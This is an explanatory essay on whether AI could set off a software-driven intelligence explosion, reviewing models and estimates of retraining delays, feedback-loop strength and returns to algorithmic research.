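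More generally, if the pace would double after n doublings of software without retraining, it doubles after n + 1 with retraining. In the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, retraining raises the number from 10 to 11, which hardly matters. If one doubling were enough, retraining would raise the number to two, and acceleration would take twice as long. Retraining therefore slows the most extreme scenarios the most. As long as the laboratory can keep shortening its runs, retraining never turns an accelerating loop into a slowing one.

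Davidson assumes that research stops while the new model trains. A laboratory can do both at once, which would reduce the delay. But he also assumes that training can use all the chips efficiently however short the run becomes. Training is a long series of updates to the model's parameters, and each update has to wait for the previous one. A laboratory can spread each update across more chips, but eventually the chips spend most of their time exchanging results. If that limit comes early, retraining could delay an explosion much more than Davidson's assumptions imply.

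Trading efficiency for speed also depends on efficiency gains that don't need larger runs. In Cunningham's extreme model with A and T both at 100, capability is 10,000. If the laboratory halves the length of its training run on the same chips, T falls to 50 and capability can't exceed 2,500, even with perfect algorithms. If the need for scale is milder, as in Gundlach's experiments, the laboratory can still make the trade but gains less speed.

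### Why a sudden start makes the delay longer

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, in which the delay is much larger. The model assumes that an AI able to do all AI research has just finished a 100-day training run that used 10^29 operations, and that software is improving about ten times as fast as it does today. In one version, each improvement immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the other, half of the compute goes to research and half to further training, and the researchers become more productive only as the training takes effect.

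The table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model. Davidson expects real progress to hit some other limit before then. The lower rows also assume faster progress at the start.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

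Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if the first run lasts 30 days, or two and a half times in the fastest case. Both increases are far more than 20 percent.

The difference comes from how suddenly automation arrives. In the spreadsheet, the laboratory enters the explosion with training runs as long as today's, even though its research is already ten times as fast. Because so much training has already gone into the existing model, better methods take a while to add much to it. After 60 days, the total has grown only from 1 × 10^29 to 1.6 × 10^29 operations' worth of training. In the simpler analysis, research speeds up gradually and the laboratory shortens its runs along the way, so they are already short by the time research is ten times as fast.

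Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs are already much shorter when it starts, or AI improves a lot by other means. The spreadsheet may underestimate how long this would take, because in it, new training adds to what the model has already learned, while a new architecture would usually require training from scratch.

Developers can also improve AI systems without training a model from scratch. They can improve the instructions a model receives, give it better tools, fine-tune it on new examples, or store its parameters with fewer digits so that each copy runs on less compute. If such changes turn out to be powerful, the column without retraining is the better guide. Davidson leaves them out of his estimates of the delay, and he doesn't say how much improvement they could yield before they ran out.

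### Infinity requires ever shorter generations

A model that reaches infinity after a few months makes an assumption about retraining that is easy to miss. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, from one AI system to the improved system that it helps to build. He proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only under two conditions. Capability must keep growing past every limit as the generations continue, and the generation times must add up to a finite total:

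g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … < ∞

Here g₁ is the length of the first generation, g₂ the length of the second, and so on.

If every generation needs a three-month training run and makes a finite improvement, however large, capability cannot become infinite by any date, because only four generations fit into a year. It can still grow faster than any exponential. For example, if the first generation doubles capability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8, and so on, capability is 1,024 times its starting level after one year and about 69 billion times after two.

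If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, the lengths are 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, which add up to six months. Infinitely many generations fit into that time, so capability would become infinite even if each generation added only one unit. But generations can keep getting shorter without capability ever becoming infinite. If their lengths are 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on, the total has no upper bound, so only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, with about 30 in the first year and about 1,670 in the first two years.

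Ord warns against confusing the generation time with the doubling time, the time it takes for capability to double. In the example with a fixed three-month run, the doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, then 1, then 0.75, and keeps falling towards zero. Someone who looked only at the doubling time might mistakenly expect capability to become infinite within a finite time. Eth and Davidson's toy model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months only because its AI researchers benefit from each improvement at once. If they had to wait three months for every new model, efficiency would stay finite.

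Davidson's shorter training runs could meet Ord's condition if they kept getting shorter forever, but software would probably reach its limits first. Suppose a laboratory halves the length of its training run for every six doublings of efficiency, and software can improve by 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings. The run would then shrink from three months to a little under a day. Ord also expects generation times to stop falling at some minimum. Some feedback loops may take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the program around itself. But he thinks they cover so little of AI development that they would soon stop helping unless the model improved too.

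### A slower explosion could still be very fast

An intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense could still happen even if capability can't become infinite. If each generation improves capability by 10 percent and takes three months, capability grows by 46 percent a year. If automation cuts that time to one week and can't shorten it any more, growth stops accelerating, but capability still grows about 140-fold a year.

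Ord thinks a path like this is quite plausible. Growth would start exponential at a human pace and speed up as AI took over more of the research and the generations became shorter. Once the generations reached their minimum length, growth would be exponential again at a much higher rate, until capability approached its own limit. He points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

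The supply of training data may cause a similar delay. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that developers now get much of their best data from people, by improving text from the internet or paying experts to demonstrate tasks. An AI that had surpassed people would have to make better data from scratch. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce better data than humans can.

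By contrast, Cunningham's extreme model would stop software progress on fixed chips. If progress depends on ever larger runs, observers should eventually see the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability stop falling. If retraining is the main constraint, the length of training runs matters more. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A laboratory that had cut its main training run from three months to one month would already have removed part of the delay in Davidson's spreadsheet.

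## Where the scaling slope enters the self-improvement loop

Better software can help an automated laboratory in two ways. If AI takes less compute to run, the same chips can run more AI researchers. If it takes less compute to train, the laboratory can use the same chips to train a more capable model and get smarter researchers. The slope of a training-compute scaling law matters only for calculating the second effect.

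### More researchers or smarter researchers

Chan and colleagues work through both cases in the supplement to their September 2026 paper. They assume that AI does all the research, leave out limits on compute and data, and use the earlier equation for software progress, dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

In the first case, every improvement reduces the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If a future expert-level AI needs that many tokens for a day's work, and no more compute per token than current models, OpenAI could support 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. If better software then halves the compute per token, OpenAI could support 40 million. The workforce is proportional to A, so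 progress accelerates if r (λ/β) is above 1, as before.

In the second case, every improvement reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The laboratory uses the savings to train a more capable model, so it has the same number of researchers but better ones. To use the same equation, Chan and colleagues must convert greater ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers. They assume that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, and call this assumption "potentially questionable".

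The condition is then r > 1 again. The slope doesn't appear in it here either, but it is implicit in the assumption. By Kaplan's law, doubling training efficiency lowers the loss by 3.4 percent, so the assumption implies that one AI with a 3.4 percent lower loss can replace two of its predecessors. This could overstate or understate the value of a lower loss. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case greater ability could be worth much more than greater numbers.

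In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls growth through ever more copies of the same AI an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". He thinks models of it give something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming smarter, and the best path presumably involves both. He considers the lack of models of an actual intelligence explosion an important gap.

### A condition with three factors

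Cunningham and colleagues partly fill that gap by treating the value of smarter researchers as something to measure. In their model, better algorithms raise capability, capability raises research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Research effort, F, combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one quantity.

The growth rate of A is F^λ / A^β, as before. To see whether growth speeds up, we can follow a one percent rise in A around the loop:

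1. Capability rises by m percent.
2. Research effort rises by x percent for each percent of extra capability, so it rises by x × m percent.
3. The top of the fraction, F^λ, rises by λ × x × m percent.
4. The bottom, A^β, rises by β percent.

Growth speeds up if the top rises by more than the bottom, which means that λ × x × m must be greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives

r × x × m > 1

Here r is the return to research, x is the response of research effort to capability, and m is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Their product is the strength of the loop. If it is below 1, growth slows unless outside inputs keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues derive this condition without assuming that λ and β are constant, so the strength of the loop can change as AI improves.

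Chan's condition, r > 1, is the special case in which x × m equals 1. If r is 1.2, x × m only has to exceed 0.83.

A scaling law can help estimate only one of the three factors, m. It contains no information about how much more research a smarter AI would do or how much research the next improvement will take.

### Why the size of the slope means little by itself

In Ord's scaling paradox, accuracy grows only as the 1/20th power of compute. If capability is measured by accuracy, and algorithms and compute affect it equally, m is 0.05. With r at 1, the loop then sustains itself only if research effort grows faster than the 20th power of accuracy (x > 20).

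How large x has to be depends on the scale we use to measure capability. If we measure it by the 20th power of accuracy instead, m is 1 and x only has to exceed 1, even though the AI and its prospects haven't changed.

Any change of capability scale that multiplies m by some number divides x by the same number, so their product, x × m, doesn't depend on the scale. This product is the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by one percent. A nearly flat scaling curve therefore isn't evidence of a weak loop until someone has measured x on the same scale.

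Claims about whether capability is accelerating are more fragile because they depend on how capability is measured. Ord gives the example of chess computers, whose Elo ratings have risen in a straight line. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which a player twice as strong as an opponent has two-to-one odds of winning. The same progress is exponential on that measure.

### What scaling studies measure

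Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, since weak models score near zero on it and strong ones near 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on a common scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The ECI's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

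A model's ECI score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 6.5, so doubling the compute adds 4.5 points and increasing it by one percent adds 0.065. They define capability as e^ECI, so the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute is 6.5, and x is the proportional increase in research effort for each ECI point.

But the loop depends on how capability responds to better algorithms, while scaling studies measure how it responds to more training compute. The two responses are equal only if capability depends on effective compute, A × T, and that assumption is false for algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. In the extreme model from the previous section, min(A, T) × T, a scaling study would find a slope of 2 when A is larger than T, although the correct value of m is zero. Cunningham and colleagues mention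 the scale problem but still consider m the best measured of their factors.

### Putting numbers into the condition

If algorithmic efficiency, A, has been growing at a steady rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A has tripled each year. The number of staff at leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so they take research effort to have tripled too, however the two are weighted. That makes r equal to ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

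With m at 6.5, the condition is 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must be above about 0.15, which means each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from doubling A would double research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on the value of x, but they offer a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, its programming agent. At that time, studies hadn't shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic staff surveyed for the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview said AI made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain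 over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09 per point.

The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Doubling A would raise research effort by 48 percent, but it would take a 100 percent increase to keep growth from slowing. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points for the loop to have sustained itself.

The fourfold gain is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from a survey in which people estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The survey was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between two other models. The fourfold gain also covers only human labour, whereas research effort includes compute. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold (4^(1/3)). In that case x is about 0.03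 and the loop's strength is 0.19. This is near the top of Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2, though his estimate is for a loop in which AI does all the research.

Averaging over 16 points could also make the loop look weaker than it now is. If productivity doubled twice and the second doubling came in the last four points, x over those four points would be 0.17, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think x has been rising. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues, who rely on this calibration, say the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

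### Estimating the research response from spending

One can also estimate x from budget shares, without relying on people's reports of their own productivity. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. For example, if AI researchers take up 20 percent of a research budget, one percent more of their labour should raise research effort by about 0.2 percent.

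Cunningham and colleagues write effective AI labour as K × C^γ, where K is the inference compute that runs the AI researchers and C is their capability. The exponent γ measures how much the researchers' quality matters compared with their number. The research response x is then γ multiplied by inference's share of research spending. They report that older research on trading training compute for inference compute implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3.

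Multiplying γ by m gives roughly 1 to 2. Doubling training efficiency would therefore make each AI researcher worth about two to four of the old ones, so Chan's questionable assumption may be about right, or even conservative. This evidence is weak because γ combines results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

The larger gap is the share of research spending that goes to inference, for which there are no public data. For x to reach 0.15, inference would have to take about half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15. An automated laboratory that spent most of its money on experiments would have a weak self-improvement loop even with very capable researchers, which is another form of the compute bottleneck.

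### How the verdict changes with the inputs

The first row of the table is Cunningham's calibration. The other rows are calculated with the same formula and are not results from the paper. The last column uses the value of 0.087 per point derived from the fourfold gain in productivity.

| Change | r | m | Research response needed | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.5 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
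| Half the scaling slope | 1 | 3.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 2.1 | 6.5 | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year | 0.48 | 6.5 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, with a slope that fits recent progress | 2.1 | 3.8 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

The conclusion reverses if the rate for algorithms is tenfold. That rate is a serious possibility, because Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated one that high for the whole development process, whereas the threefold rate covers only pretraining.

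However, a tenfold rate doesn't fit well with a slope of 6.5. Together they imply that better algorithms alone add 15 ECI points a year. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by only 14 points a year since September 2024, and training compute was presumably growing as well. If compute grew fourfold and algorithms improved tenfold each year, effective compute grew 40-fold a year, and a slope of 3.8 would match the 14 points a year. The loop's strength is then higher than in the original calibration but still below 1.

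Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they didn't know how much the company spent on AI coding, and because their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024. If total effort is now growing much faster and algorithms aren't improving faster in response, r is lower than 1.

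### When a flatter slope means a stronger loop

Halving the slope doubles the threshold only if nothing else changes. But researchers often use the slope to estimate how fast algorithms are improving, so a different slope also changes r.

Ho and colleagues estimated the slope from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models built from the same recipe. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so when comparing models from different years, it is hard to tell which caused the improvement. Comparing models within a family avoids this problem. Their average slope is equivalent to roughly 4 or 5 ECI points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet one uses to convert the units, which is lower than Cunningham's 6.5.

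They then estimated how much of the yearly gain in capability could come from growth in compute, and attributed the rest to algorithms. The steepest of the three slopes implied that the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 4 a year, and the flattest implied a factor of 20. Their central estimate was a factor of 6, with a range from 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty came from the slope. They were suspicious of the flattest one, from Llama 3.1, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

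The same reasoning applies to the recent trend. If the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year while training compute grows fourfold, a slope of 6.5 means that compute accounts for 9 points and algorithms for the other 5. Halving the slope lowers compute's contribution to 4.5 points and raises that of algorithms to 9.5. The product r × m is the number of points that algorithms add each year, divided by the growth rate of research effort (ln 3). Halving the slope therefore nearly doubles r × m, so the threshold for x falls from 0.22 to 0.12.

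If we hold the observed rate of progress fixed, a flatter scaling law modestly strengthens the case for a feedback loop, because it implies that compute contributed less to past progress and research contributed more. This reverses the usual argument that a flat curve shows AI will be hard to improve. It also assumes that algorithms account for all the progress compute can't explain, but some of that progress may have occurred because larger runs made new methods more valuable.

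### Bends in the curve

The condition so far is about algorithmic efficiency. Capability could level off even while efficiency accelerates, if each doubling of effective compute adds fewer ECI points than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues account for this by adding a fourth term to the product r × x × m. The term equals the percentage change in m for each percent of growth in A, divided by β. If β is 0.6 and the slope falls by 10 percent with every doubling of A, the term is about −0.25, so r × x × m must exceed 1.25 before capability accelerates. They think the term's true value is close to zero, because ECI has risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude.

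A straight line on the ECI may still not describe the ability the loop depends on, which is improving algorithms. That ability could rise more or less steeply than an average over many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes rapidly better at optimising algorithms but not at most other economically useful work. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kinds of AI excel in fields where nobody can automatically score the answers.

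### Cheaper inference and more chips

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues also model feedback from inference methods, which make models more efficient to run. Better inference methods let the laboratory run more AI researchers, who can improve both inference and training. This second loop can push the total above 1 even if the original loop is too weak to do so alone. With the original loop at 0.56, the second would have to add at least 0.44. They think it adds little at present, because agents trying to speed up the training of a small model have stopped finding good ideas after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

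The scaling slope also matters when more capable AI can earn money that pays for more training compute, although this is not strictly software improving itself on fixed chips. Taken alone, this loop sustains itself if the elasticity of income with respect to capability, times the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute, exceeds 1. With a slope of 6.5, each ECI point would have to raise income by about 15 percent.

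Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of roughly threefold a year for AI companies. If capability rises by 14 points a year and causes all of that growth, each point raises revenue by about 8 percent, and the strength of this loop is 0.51. Adding the 0.56 from research gives slightly more than 1. That sum is too rough to support a conclusion, because revenue also grows as more people hear about AI and learn to use it, and investors, not customers, fund much of the laboratories' spending. This loop is also slower than the research loop, because it requires building chips and data centres. But the money buys training compute, so the slope measured in scaling studies applies directly, without assuming that better algorithms affect capability in the same way as more compute.

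## What past data say about the returns to software research

Every version of the self-improvement condition contains r, the returns to software research. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, and Forethought's range is 0.4 to 3.6, so it is still unsettled whether the condition holds. The reply that scaling laws cover only one way to improve AI also depends on r, because it relies on research having returns separate from those of compute. But researchers had more compute every year while they were finding better algorithms, so some of what looks like a return to research may be a return to compute.

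### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* compared a hundred image-recognition models and found that, every nine months, better algorithms contributed as much as doubling the compute. Over the same period, the number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Each doubling of researchers therefore came with 13/9, or about 1.4, doublings of efficiency.

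Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that this shortcut is exact if efficiency and effort have both settled into steady growth. If a field still has many easy improvements left, efficiency grows faster than researchers could sustain, and the shortcut gives too high a value.

The chess program Stockfish shows how large the error can be. Erdil and colleagues converted its gains in Elo rating into savings of computing time, counting about 100 points as a doubling of efficiency, and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, so the shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the full equation for software progress to data from 2013 to 2024, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, 23 percent annual growth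 in testing sustains only about 19 percent annual growth in efficiency, so the 55 percent rate would not have been sustainable.

This is their best data on software, and the estimate is below 1, but the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. The estimate is of the returns to experiments, because effort is measured in test runs on a computer rather than in people.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They counted the authors who had published on each subject and used a Bayesian method, which starts with a broad range of values and narrows it using data. The starting range for r had a median of 1 and ran from 0.03 to 37.

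| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every (implied) | Shortcut | Median r | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

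For reinforcement learning, efficiency here means needing less practice, not less compute. Logic solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, within a set of limits.

Fast progress doesn't imply a high r. Logic solvers improved much more slowly than image recognition, but their r is more than twice as high because the number of researchers grew so slowly. That estimate is fragile because it relies on a two-year doubling time inferred from two things: a statement in one paper's abstract that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, and the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

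The ranges also don't account for the possibility that the number of authors is the wrong measure of effort, which is the most awkward source of error. Erdil and colleagues say their results are sensitive to the choice of measure and that they had too little data to choose one in a principled way.

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, partly because preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r was at least as high for language models. They also made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general, which they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt". The median family of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year while the number of American programmers grew about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of 4.

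They then allow for up to a doubling of r because their data leave out improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps another doubling because the data leave out new capabilities. That gives a best guess of roughly 1 to 4, which they cut to 0.5 to 2 because the supply of chips would be fixed. They give reasons for the cut but don't measure how large it should be.

### How fast algorithms have improved

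The numerator, the rate of software progress, is uncertain too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, or falls about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relied on a 2024 study for its estimate of two- to sixfold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates close to this one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, and a study of open-model prices found about threefold after allowing for cheaper hardware. Their agreement adds only limited support, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the study's is based on what users pay to run models, not what developers spend to train them.

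Other estimates are much further apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gets ninefold by multiplying the threefold gain in pretraining by Anthropic's informal estimate of a further threefold gain from later training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for models released from 2023 to 2025.

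The last column of the table assumes, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that research effort triples each year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Pretraining, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | 0.4 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3 times | 1 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Pretraining and later training | 9 times | 2 |
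| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, all training | 16 to 60 times | 2.5 to 3.7 |

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. Before about 2023, pretraining accounted for most of what a language model could do, so a study of pretraining alone missed little. Since then, developers have gained a great deal from reinforcement learning and other training done after pretraining, which the threefold figure leaves out.

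MIRI's estimate also differs in that it measures how fast developers can reproduce a capability that someone else has already reached. It fits a line to the models that set a new record for the least compute used to reach each capability level. Reproducing a capability is easier than reaching it first. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that smaller companies can in effect multiply their compute severalfold by training on the output of larger models. The larger model's training compute isn't counted in the smaller company's total, so the gain looks like better software. An AI at the frontier has no larger model to copy, so the catch-up rate probably overstates how fast it could improve.

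To check their statistical estimate, Ho and colleagues compared pairs of models in which the newer one matched the older one with less compute. They found efficiency gains from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. They call the method quite unreliable. For example, if a new model appears a month after an old one and needs a fifth of the compute, annualizing this gives a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, a year.

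For research that advances the frontier, threefold is a reasonable figure for pretraining, and a figure near tenfold for the whole process is plausible but poorly measured. The threefold figure gives an r of 1, and the tenfold figure gives an r of about 2.

### Labour and compute grew together

Even an accurate growth rate for algorithms wouldn't be enough to estimate the returns to software research, because the denominator of the fraction contains more than one input. Erdil and colleagues ran into a similar problem with the American economy. Productivity grew 1.4 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort grew 5.2 percent, so r is about 0.27. But the two rose so closely together that the 67 years of data are only about as informative about λ and β separately as three independent years would be. Erdil and colleagues couldn't even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity.

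In AI, experiment compute and the number of researchers rose together. Erdil and colleagues note that counting authors, as they do, could miss experiment compute as an input. Chan and colleagues warn that r would be lower than estimates from historical data if compute were fixed or growing slowly.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, tried to correct for this with figures for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT. Each year, OpenAI's spending on compute grew 3.7-fold, its staff grew 2.3-fold, and algorithms for language models became three times as efficient. The natural logarithms of these factors give continuous growth rates of 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1 a year.

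These figures are perfectly consistent with the progress coming from researchers, from compute, or from any mixture of the two. Crediting researchers with all of it gives an r of 1.3 (1.1 divided by 0.85), while crediting compute with all of it implies that more researchers would have added nothing.

To choose a mixture, Ho and Whitfill look at how companies spend their research money. If markets are competitive, compute's share of the budget equals its elasticity. They put the share at 59 to 75 percent and use 67 percent. They also set σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 1, so that labour can partly make up for missing compute. Then

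growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

This r is the return when both inputs grow together. On a fixed stock of chips only labour grows, and doubling it raises research effort by just 26 percent. The return to labour alone is a third as large:

0.33 × 0.96 = 0.32

The result is 0.40 if compute's share is 59 percent and 0.23 if the share is 75 percent. With a result of 0.32, a 1,000-fold increase in the AI workforce would eventually make algorithms only about nine times as efficient, and the self-improvement loop would slow down.

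Ho and Whitfill make the same cut to estimates based on the number of papers, including one of their own for language models, and all of them fall below 1. The figure for computer vision drops from 1.4 to about 0.5. This cut is less certain because the two-thirds share describes a company like OpenAI today, and a university group working on image recognition in 2015 may have divided its money differently.

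The correction is fairly robust to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the return to labour alone is 0.66. It reaches 1 only if they improve about 33-fold a year, which is within MIRI's range for catch-up progress but well above the estimates for progress at the frontier.

The share of the budget is a weaker point. It shows how much one percent more compute would help at today's mix of people and chips, but only if companies know this and spend accordingly. A company that buys chips early to keep them from its rivals, or to serve its customers later, would make compute look more important to research than it is. If σ is below 1, compute's importance would rise as AI labour became abundant, and even 0.32 would be too high. In separate work, Whitfill and Wu found labour and compute to be strong substitutes by one estimate and strong complements by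 another, which doesn't settle whether σ is below 1.

### The case for returns above 1

Davidson and Houlden consider fixed compute too, yet their median is 1.2. They begin with computer vision and make five adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields smarter researchers (doubles r) | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining (raise it by 45 percent) | 4 |
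| Experiment compute stops growing (lowers it by a quarter) | 3 |
| Researchers can't move to ever larger hardware (multiplies it by 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation (subtracts 0.5) | 1.2 |

The factor for smarter researchers is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two doubling times for efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found a doubling time of nine months, while OpenAI found 16 months when it kept the required accuracy fixed. Davidson and Houlden take the difference as a sign of how much researchers gain from working at new scales.

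Forethought disagrees most with Ho and Whitfill about how much r falls when compute stops growing. Forethought cuts r by a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill cut it by two thirds. A quarter looks small even by Forethought's own assumptions. Its model gives labour and compute equal weight, so if the two had been growing equally fast, removing the growth in compute should halve r. Forethought's final estimate would then be about 0.8. With a cut of two thirds, it would be about 0.5.

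Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that near-frontier experiments matter most and that their number hasn't grown. If so, extra experiments can't explain past progress, which must be credited to researchers' work. With Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, r would then return to 1.3. But if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, adding researchers may help little without the compute to run more of them.

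Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments could keep growing on fixed chips. But this must have helped in the past as well. Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments a given set of chips can run. Research effort at OpenAI then grew at 1.89 instead of 1.15, because better algorithms as well as more chips increased the number of experiments. The same progress took more effort, so r is only 0.58. On fixed chips, experiments and AI researchers would grow together, so the full return of 0.58 would apply, but that is still below 1.

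Ho and Whitfill's own caveat may do more to support the optimists' view. OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies, and effort across the field has probably grown more slowly than effort at OpenAI. If it grew half as fast, the return to labour alone would be 0.63 instead of 0.32. It is hard to judge how much outside work should count, because many ideas from small academic projects may fail in the largest models.

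The value of smarter researchers could also close much of the gap. Ho and Whitfill get 0.32 by treating better software as more copies of the same AI. If Davidson and Houlden's two upward adjustments are right, r rises to about 0.9, but their last two reductions would bring it back down to a little under 0.4. An r above 1 remains possible, but on the present figures it requires several favourable assumptions to hold at once, and the historical data don't show that they do.

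### Progress in algorithms or progress in data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into compute and a remainder, which they call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of the remainder over the previous three years came from better data. He grants that two changes of method were important: reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and final tuning. But he points out that both depend heavily on their datasets, and he considers other inventions, such as the Muon optimizer, minor by comparison.

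Millidge argues largely from his experience in the field. Patel and Han's experiment supports his view, since newer datasets helped their small models more than newer designs did. But they call the conclusion that most progress came from data "a naive interpretation" of the result. Experiments on small models also underestimate any design whose advantage grows with scale, such as the Transformer.

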